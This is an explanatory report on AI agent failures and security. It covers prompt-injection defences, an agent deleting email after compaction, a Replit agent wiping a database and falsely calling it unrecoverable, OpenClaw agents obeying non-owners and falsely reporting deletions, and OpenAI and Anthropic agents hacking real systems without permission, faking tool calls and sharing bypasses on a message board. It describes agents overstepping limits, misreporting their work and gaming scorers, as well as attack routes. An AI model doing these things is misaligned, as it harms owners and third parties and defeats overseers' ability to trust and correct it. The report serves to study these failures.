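Many harmful actions also look normal. Zhang and Jiang tested a safety system that had caught all 176 requests for generic criminal help, such as help with cybercrime. It blocked only 4 of the 27 payments, emails and other actions that injected text had prompted. A payment to a thief goes through the same banking tool as the rent, and the system could not tell them apart because it had no information about what the user had asked for. The gap was partly due to the system's hand-written rules, since a general language model used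 as the judge caught around 60% of each kind of harm.

Better filters have reduced attack success rates much further. When Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment, the attacker's success rate was 8.0% against Opus 4.5 without added safeguards. The company's older safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For Opus 5, Anthropic combined checks on incoming text with a classifier that reviews risky actions before they happen, and no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Real attackers can also study the defence and adapt to it.

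Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic has enough confidence in these safeguards, which it calls auto mode, to make them the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. On those plans, a classifier now reviews many actions that a person previously had to approve.

David C considers it more important to limit what a deceived model can do, using ordinary program code that the model cannot override. One rule, from an online discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's newsletter would then have only the powers its owner would give that stranger.

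A developer can put this into practice with two models. The first receives only the owner's request and plans the steps. The second reads the newsletter but has no tools and can only return a summary. Ordinary code passes the summary to the owner without letting it change the plan. The hidden sentence may distort the summary, but it cannot start a search for the tax return. This design makes the agent less flexible. It could not carry out the request in the accountant's email, and the more strictly a developer fixes the plan in advance, the more the agent resembles a fixed pipeline.

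Kodathala's system, aiAuthZ, instead puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, on a separate computer that the agent cannot alter. The checkpoint verifies which user sent the latest message and applies rules about which tools, files and recipients that user's agent may use. In the developer's own tests in a simulated bank, it blocked all seven actions that attackers had induced, along with one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Kodathala acknowledges that an injected instruction can still succeed if it asks for something the user is allowed to do, and that several permitted actions may add up to a harmful one. When testers left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the model used them and bypassed the checkpoint.

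Willison advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid the full trifecta. That is safer than relying on detection, but it rules out an assistant that reads all of its owner's mail and acts on it, which many people want. Owners who accept the risk can at least keep detailed logs. An attacker will probably need several attempts, and David C notes that failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

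David C writes in the NCSC article that there is a good chance nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, and he recommends against using a language model where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as nearly immune within Anthropic's own software, but still treats injection as an active security problem. The lower attack success rates help an owner whose agent handles small matters, but they are less reassuring where one successful attack could empty an account.

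### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. One of the exchange's internal AI tools helped them move from one employee's computer to others. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a hacking group that works for North Korea, which denies involvement.

The attack took months, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), which draws on Binance's incident report. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues who worked on the company's wallets. In September, they offered a different engineer a fake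 job and held a video interview. The supposed skills test contained malware, which the engineer ran on a company computer.

On October 20, the hackers used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. On one, which belonged to the engineer from June, they found a token that let them install programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, reached the service that authorises payments from the company's wallets, and moved the money. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

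Binance has not explained what the AI tool was or how the hackers used it, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (2026). The hackers may have planted text for the tool to read, or they may have used the infected computer to give it orders as if they were the engineer. The second method would not be prompt injection, so a model that resisted every hidden instruction would not have stopped it. Either way, the tool apparently gave the hackers a path from one employee's machine to those of colleagues. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

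The security executive Ori Segal thinks the new element in the Binance attack was the use of the company's own AI tool. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* (2026) summarises his comments, in which he notes that the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the infected software and the overly broad permissions, did not require a language model. This seems a fair reading of what Binance has published. The attack also depended on old security failures, and the public evidence does not show whether the hackers could have succeeded without the AI tool.

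Attackers also run their own agents. In that case they don't need hidden text, because as the user they can give the agent its goal directly. They still have to get past the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and Willison uses a separate term, jailbreaking, for tricking a model into ignoring that training. Kodathala cites a state-sponsored espionage campaign, GTG-1002, in which coding agents did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work against roughly 30 targets.

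## What goes wrong when nobody attacks the agent?

An agent can delete its owner's files or send private data to the wrong person with no attacker involved. Chatbots make the same underlying errors, since any language model can misread a request or forget what a user told it earlier. A person using a chatbot may notice a mistake before acting on it, but an agent can carry out a mistaken command at once and then build on the mistake in its next step.

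### Harm to the agent's own user

Zhang and Jiang use the term "owner-harm" for damage that an agent does to the person or company that deployed it. In their definition, *U* measures how good a situation is for the owner. If the agent's work changes the situation from *s*₀ to *s*′, owner-harm occurs when *U*(*s*′) < *U*(*s*₀) and at least one of the agent's actions helped cause the change. They list eight categories, with an example of each:

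| Category | Example | Attacker involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | Slack AI revealed access tokens from private channels | Yes |
| Infrastructure exposure | AI-written cloud settings left live databases open | No |
| Privacy exposure | Microsoft 365 Copilot forwarded confidential emails | Yes |
| Inner-circle leak | Samsung employees pasted secret source code into ChatGPT | No |
| Asset destruction | Coding agents deleted live folders after a vague request to clean up | No |
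| Exfiltration through permitted tools | Copilot hid data in the web addresses of images | Yes |
| Hijacking | False entries in AutoGPT's memory made it serve an attacker in later sessions | Yes |
| Unauthorised autonomy | Air Canada's chatbot promised refund terms that the airline had not approved | No |

The entries on cloud settings and deleted folders describe general patterns, and at Samsung the employees leaked the information themselves. The definition is also very broad. It covers actions whether or not the owner authorised them, so it would include a sensible purchase that turned out badly.

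A programmer who asks an agent to clean up a folder may want it tidied, but the agent may interpret the request as an instruction to delete whatever looks unused. A chatbot that made the same mistake would suggest a delete command, and the programmer might recognise the danger before running it. An agent with write access can run the command itself. A chatbot can also do damage without any tools if a company lets it make promises to customers, as in the Air Canada case.

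Zhang and Jiang's safety system, which missed most injected payments and emails, did better on scenarios they wrote themselves. It caught every credential leak, but only 64% of asset destruction cases and 70% of unauthorised autonomy cases. They wrote these scenarios after tuning the system, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want) at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue wrote on X that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac Mini hosting it.

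The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces the agent's long history with a shorter version, and that her instruction to wait disappeared in the process.

Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500, so about 400 emails will fill it. The summary will almost certainly keep the goal of clearing the inbox, since every step so far has served it. But it may leave out the instruction to wait as a minor detail, because that instruction appeared only once, at the start of hundreds of pages of mail. If the summary records only that the user wants a clear inbox and that 250 messages can go, the obvious next step is to delete them. The model cannot detect the omission, because nothing in its new prompt refers to the missing instruction.

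A long job may need many compactions, and the instruction has to survive all of them. If it has an independent 98% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A small test inbox may never fill the context window, so weeks of success with one are little evidence that the risk is low.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two features of OpenClaw that can help. It adds certain files to the prompt on every turn, so a rule written in one of them survives compaction. It also prompts the agent to save important information before compaction, though this works only if the model identifies what is important. Neither feature forces the agent to obey the rule, and the agent can edit the files. A safer option is to give the agent a credential that lets it read and label email but not delete it, so the owner loses no email if the agent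 forgets the rule.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had already declared a freeze on changes. According to his posts on X, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

The agent later wrote that it had panicked when a query returned no results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible account whether or not it is accurate. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent.

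The freeze existed only as text in the prompt, and the agent's credentials still let it change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. It would also offer a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Separating the databases protects live data even when the model misreads a query or ignores an instruction.

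### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, is the most detailed public study of how such failures arise. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, memory that lasted across sessions, and access to email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

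Many of the researchers played attackers, but most of them simply asked for things in conversation. A confused colleague or a pushy stranger could have made some of the same requests.

The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. Two of them, Doug and Mira, listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Another researcher told an agent called Ash that an urgent problem required a list of recent emails. Ash supplied the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. OpenClaw's instructions name the owner, but the model cannot reliably verify who wrote a request.

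A researcher took over an agent named Ash by changing a display name to match its owner's. The first attempt, in a channel they had already used, failed because Ash compared the account numbers and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. Ash deleted its memory and configuration files on request and gave the researcher administrative control. Putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions would partly fix this on Discord, but an agent that works across many services may have no such number to check.

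Agents also disclosed secrets they had just refused to share. The researchers planted a social security number, a bank account number and medical details in the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number. It had treated the number as sensitive when the request named it, but did not check the email for it before sending. The mistake exposed private data only because Jarvis had access to the mailbox.

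The best-known case began when Natalie Shapira emailed the agent Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash mentioned publicly that a secret existed, and Shapira asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, but Shapira kept pressing, so it offered to reset the whole email account. It asked Shapira to confirm, although she did not own the account, and then carried out the reset. This erased the email set-up on Ash's machine, and the owner had to reinstall it by hand. The password was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. In *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, Tangermann quotes Shapira as saying that she "wasn’t expecting that things would break so fast".

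Several of Ash's reports and promises turned out to be false:

| What Ash wrote | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the secret | The email was still in the online mailbox |
| It would reply by email only | It posted about the secret in a public channel |
| The record of a researcher's name was gone | The name was still in the current conversation |
| It was done responding (over a dozen times) | It answered the next person who wrote |

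A false report from an agent matters more than one from a chatbot because people use it to decide what to do next. An owner who reads that a secret is gone will probably not change the password. The agent can also rely on its own report, since the message stays in the prompt and may go into its long-term memory. A command can run successfully without completing the task. Ash's reset worked on its own machine but could not remove the copy on the provider's server. A reliable check has to inspect the final result, in this case the online mailbox.

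Other failures used up resources. When a researcher asked Ash to update a file and monitor it, Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and announced that the set-up was complete. Another researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, which was wasteful but inexpensive. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each put an owner's email server out of action.

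Social pressure also worked on Ash. It had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash first offered to remove the name, then erased parts of its memory and agreed to leave the server. Its owner reversed the decision to leave with one message. After the two weeks, Shapira posed as the owner and told Ash that a named person was dangerous, and Ash sent the accusation to its whole mailing list. In another test, which used a form of prompt injection, Ash removed people from the server because a document that a researcher could edit listed them as banned.

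An agent called Quinn repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error" while answering questions about politically sensitive subjects, including the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The researchers attribute this to the Chinese company that hosts Kimi, Quinn's underlying model. An owner who relies on an agent for news summaries might not know why an answer is missing.

The agents also did some things well. They refused to forge the sender of an email, to alter records in a mailbox directly and to spread a disguised malicious message. Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. But when a researcher claimed by email that an impostor controlled their owner's Discord account, both agents checked by asking the person using that account to confirm their identity. They were right to reject the claim,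 but this check would have failed if an impostor had controlled the account.

*Agents of Chaos* shows that these failures can happen but does not measure how often. The researchers were looking for failures, chose representative cases and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Most of the worst outcomes involved agents running on Kimi, but the study did not test the two models equally, so its results cannot be used to rank them. As Tangermann notes, OpenClaw's documentation assumes one trusted operator per agent and warns against sharing an agent among hostile users. The laboratory setup therefore went beyond the recommended use. Even so, an agent with an email account will receive requests from people other than its owner.

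The study also provides only limited evidence about unsupervised agents. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents rarely used the schedule to pursue a goal on their own, and usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. Many of the failures happened while a person was in the conversation.

### Leaks without a thief

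Private data can leak because an agent collects more than its task requires. An agent that reads the screen may capture a private message open beside the form it is filling in. In *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents*, an unconfirmed post on OpenAI's user forum, a user complains that such an agent captured private content. The user says a support agent then asked for a screenshot of the same content with only the sensitive part blurred. An owner who uses an outside model also sends the model's supplier whatever the agent puts in its prompt, whether or not the task needed it.

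An agent can also misjudge who will see what it writes. Fortune (2026) describes activity on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that a researcher linked to OpenAI's agents. The agents requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, and in doing so wrote their queries about FBI crime data, and one user's access key, into a log that anyone could read. An agent may see only an address that accepts requests and not realise, as a person might, that the statistics page is public. According to Zhang and Jiang, an agent at Meta posted on an internal forum without authorisation in March 2026 and exposed operational data for two hours.

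In the clearest case of agents passing private data to an outside service, OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that agents had posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites in 53 instances. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news summary of the company's statement, reports that the agents were working in OpenAI's research environment before the company introduced new safeguards. They had transmitted training and evaluation data while using third-party services. OpenAI said the vast majority of this data did not come from users.

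Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from ChatGPT users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their data. The links were unlisted, but anyone with the address could presumably open the image. OpenAI had most of the images removed and was still working on the rest. It called the uploads "not an appropriate use of this data", according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026).

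The severity of the leak is hard to judge. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*. Infostart's *Itt a baj, az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája privát felhasználói képeket töltött fel* (2026) points out that OpenAI also did not say whether 53 instances meant exactly 53 images. OpenAI removes names and contact details before it uses such data in training, but Reuters' sources, cited in Digital Trends' *OpenAI has a rogue AI problem*, said this process may not always remove everything. The process also breaks the link between an image and its owner's account, so OpenAI says it cannot notify the affected users.

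OpenAI treats the uploads as part of a wider problem of misaligned agents, some of which bypassed other organisations' security. The public evidence doesn't establish whether the agents that uploaded images knowingly broke a rule, but an upload harms the owner's privacy either way. An agent could upload a picture because another online tool accepts images only as web addresses.

These were research agents, and OpenAI said that it excludes business customers' data from training by default. That exclusion does not prevent a company's own agents from leaking its data. Conrad Stosz of the research organisation Transluce told Mills that an agent with access to a business's sensitive information could plausibly reveal some of it while carrying out an employee's instruction.

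### Do newer models make fewer mistakes?

Developers can reply that the best-known failures involved older models and immature software, and OpenAI's published tests support this. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, gives the model a score of 0.88 on avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex from September 2025. If the scores are success rates, the failure rate fell from 34% to 12% in about five months. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also reported that deceptive answers, such as false claims to have completed a task, had fallen from 4.8% with the earlier model o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5 in conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic.

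The first pair of figures comes from situations that OpenAI designed to provoke destructive mistakes, so 12% is not the chance that an agent will destroy something in ordinary use. The second pair comes from a chat product, where most answers do not follow long sequences of actions. Neither pair measures how often an agent sends a private file to the wrong person.

Owners may also give better models more work. If the error rate per action halves but the owner has the agent take three times as many actions, the expected number of errors rises by 50%. Each error can do more harm if the owner moves the agent from a test inbox to a real one.

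Some of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* call for better software more than a better model. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email or blocking messages from the researcher who was pressuring it. Shapira and colleagues expect engineering to fix many such problems. They are less optimistic that it will enable agents to verify who is giving them instructions or keep track of who can see each channel.

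Public incident records cannot show how much newer models have reduced these errors in real use. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that such records usually lack the information needed to find an incident's cause, including the agent's browsing history and the reasoning the model wrote before acting. For example, without the history before and after compaction, an investigator could not tell whether an agent had lost an instruction or ignored one that was still in its prompt.

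## Do agents knowingly exceed their authority?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some of them wrote beforehand that nobody had authorised them to do it. Investigators could read these remarks because current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act.

A chain of thought is imperfect evidence because a model does not write down everything that influences its next action. Researchers can check it by rerunning the agent from the same point with the restriction made clearer. If the agent then stops, it had probably misunderstood the restriction, but misunderstanding is unlikely to explain its behavior if it continues. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could only read the reasoning, but Anthropic ran such tests after similar incidents with its own models.

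### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact each other. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability.

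The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

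Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not give an attacker the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

Agents that were stuck looked for another way to pass. They all installed software from the same internal package store, and on 8 July some found that they could leave messages there for others to read. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. Agents also used previously unknown flaws in the package store to reach the internet, where one of them found working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Agents combined the credentials with flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets,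 and by the afternoon of 11 July they were running commands on its servers.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July.

The agents had little use for most of what they took. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out from public information how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. The researchers had an AI system classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified around 60% as trying to learn about the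 scorer and roughly 30% as looking for solutions or records of other attempts.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. This difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not have removed the motive that Wijk and colleagues consider more important. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

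### What the agents wrote about permission

Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In checks of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise. As the attack grew, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined it.

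A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes some that called the attack unethical and left. One agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose to do neither, though it kept using its stolen credentials. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked for consent on the message board and dropped the idea when a peer objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into granting access). The models could evidently recognise a limit and act on it, but they rarely did. No agent tried to alert a human. The handful that considered it typically reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to reach anyone.

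Messages from other agents could overcome an agent's hesitation. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. The OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* made a similar mistake when they obeyed people who were not their owners.

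OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for what they called the "collective".

Agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. At least 20% of those studied showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, made by interfering with the software that carries out the agents' commands. Wijk and colleagues found only fakes that were small tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, and they rarely mentioned hiding anything from people. But they often planned ways around automated security checks, and a few gave malicious files harmless descriptions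 that could have misled a human reviewer too.

These findings contradict an early account of the incident. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI had not known it was hacking. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right, since the agents were looking for information and apparently not trying to cause damage. But an agent that acts cautiously on someone else's server may still have written in its transcript, which only OpenAI holds, that it has no permission to be there.

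The investigation had limits. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made the agents look better than they were. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the internal research model themselves, so they could not test whether a clearer rule would have stopped it.

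### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth, from January, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. In September, it reported that it had found no other case of similar severity.

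The same outside company, Irregular, had built all four exercises. In each, Claude had to find a flag on the computer of a fictional company. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. They told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore did not have to break out of a sealed environment.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | Why it stopped |
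|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems near its original target, which had shut down | A replica of the internet, until it noticed a real company | It decided the company was out of scope |
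| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |

In July, Anthropic judged the three cases it then knew of to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Claude had mostly written that the systems were part of the exercise, and the company took this as evidence of what the model believed. After weeks of tests, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to the models' biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they are doing) and recklessness (being willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

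#### Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Mythos 5 had read that an employee of the fictional company would regularly install a certain package from PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. No such package existed, so the model tried to publish a malicious package under that name. This required a PyPI account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Early on, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then concluded that the internet it was using was probably simulated, but never tested this systematically.

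Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the run. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original didn't have to say whether the output was real. But the original left this unaddressed only 27% of the time, and in the other 72% of cases it described the output as part of the simulation. Mythos 5 could apparently recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently in the middle of a plan.

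To test for recklessness, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic added an explicit statement that the address belonged to a live computer on the public internet, the model always abandoned that route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

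A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The earlier reminder was still in the prompt, unlike the instruction that Summer Yue's agent probably lost, but the model's own recent activity seems to have outweighed it.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking real systems. Its behavior may be closest to that of a person who suspects the truth and avoids checking. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise, which suggests that it adjusted its answers to its audience. Anthropic also found occasional signs of "this is real" in the model's internal activity while the text described a simulation, but it considers this evidence weak.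 It found no sign in the reasoning that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

#### Opus 4.7 and the question it did not ask

Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually identified its target as a real company. It did so in 89% of its answers when Anthropic interrupted reruns of the attack to ask, and in 75% it also stated that it was authorised to access the system. When asked who had granted that permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

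Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the share of reruns in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was only reading. A direct note from the user reduced the share to zero. The model looks more negligent than defiant, because it respected a clear prohibition but questioned its authority in only 1.5% of reruns without one.

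#### Models that would have stopped

In July, Anthropic drew some hope from the fact that the internal research model had stopped once it recognised a real company. The later tests suggest this was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the same model end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit without any such encouragement. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it tried to end the task eight times, but the command failed because of a fault in the test software. It started exploring other machines only after the first attempt failed.

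### Newer models and the open internet

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of them, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Before these actions, the two newer models always wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real target. However, Mythos 5 has also written that an environment was simulated when it was real.

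The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its tests, so the access was not the result of a misconfiguration. The news outlet KRDO reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs across 122 cybersecurity challenges. Most of these agents ran on Mythos 5 and the rest on an OpenAI model. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

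In October, Anthropic reported problems that went beyond hacking exercises. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and while the company's staff were using it. Some of the sites belonged to governments, according to *Anthropic Says Its AI Agents Tried To Break Into Government Websites* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The cases from staff use are especially relevant to ordinary products because nobody had designed those tasks as attacks.

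### How training could teach an agent to ignore limits

The leading explanation for this behaviour is that training rewards finishing tasks. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model many tasks, scores each attempt (usually automatically), and adjusts the model to repeat whatever scored well. If the score depends only on the result, an agent that bypasses a restriction scores as well as one that obeys it.

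Broken tasks make this worse. Suppose a developer runs 100 attempts at a task that depends on a file the agent has no permission to open. The agent respects the block in 97 attempts and scores 0, but finds a way around it in the other three and scores 1. Training can then strengthen only what the agent did in those three attempts, because nothing else earned a reward. After enough such tasks, a model may come to treat restrictions as obstacles to get around, even though no developer chose to reward rule-breaking.

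OpenAI found examples of this when it reviewed its training records. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the page offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unusually broad permissions, used them to take control of the computer, and changed the time. It was rewarded. Another agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied it, and was also rewarded.

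The message board also had a precursor in training. In May, an agent that could not access a protein database file it needed left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and began to leave their own. By late May, agents were using the board to share ways of reaching the internet. This behavior did not depend on agents being given a hacking exercise. One of the earliest attempts to break through the package store came from an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet and could not open its links.

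OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal research model. That fits the explanation but does not prove it, since a model also becomes more capable during training and may find more ways around a block for that reason alone. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, reward only one for solutions that break the limits, and compare how they behave afterwards.

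Anthropic's evidence is less supportive. The company found biased reasoning in its training records, but the rate did not rise during training, and it could not identify a single root cause. However, OpenAI counted attempts to get around limits, while Anthropic counted distorted interpretations of evidence, and training could encourage one without the other. Anthropic also found that adding more training exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning.

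### Faulty tests or faulty models?

Some evidence suggests that the tests were to blame. The companies told models to attack something, gave many of them tasks they could not complete, and removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic's prompts gave false information about internet access, and one model could not quit when it tried. OpenAI let some agents work far longer than its products allow, and agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Blaming the tests explains why trouble was concentrated in the unsolved tasks, and why a model that was allowed to stop did so.

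Safeguards make a large difference. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

Several findings point to a fault in the models themselves, which a better sandbox would contain but not fix. Faulty tests do not explain why an agent would write that it had no permission and then continue. They also do not explain why Mythos 5 acted harmfully more than twice as often as newer models in the same simulated exercises, or why stronger evidence that a target was real changed what it wrote but not how it acted. The British tests had no accidental internet connection that could account for the results.

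Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own, and most of what OpenAI's agents did was meant to help themselves or other agents pass a test. That is a narrower problem than an agent that wants power or freedom for its own sake, but it can still do great harm. Hugging Face's servers were just as exposed whatever the agents' motive.

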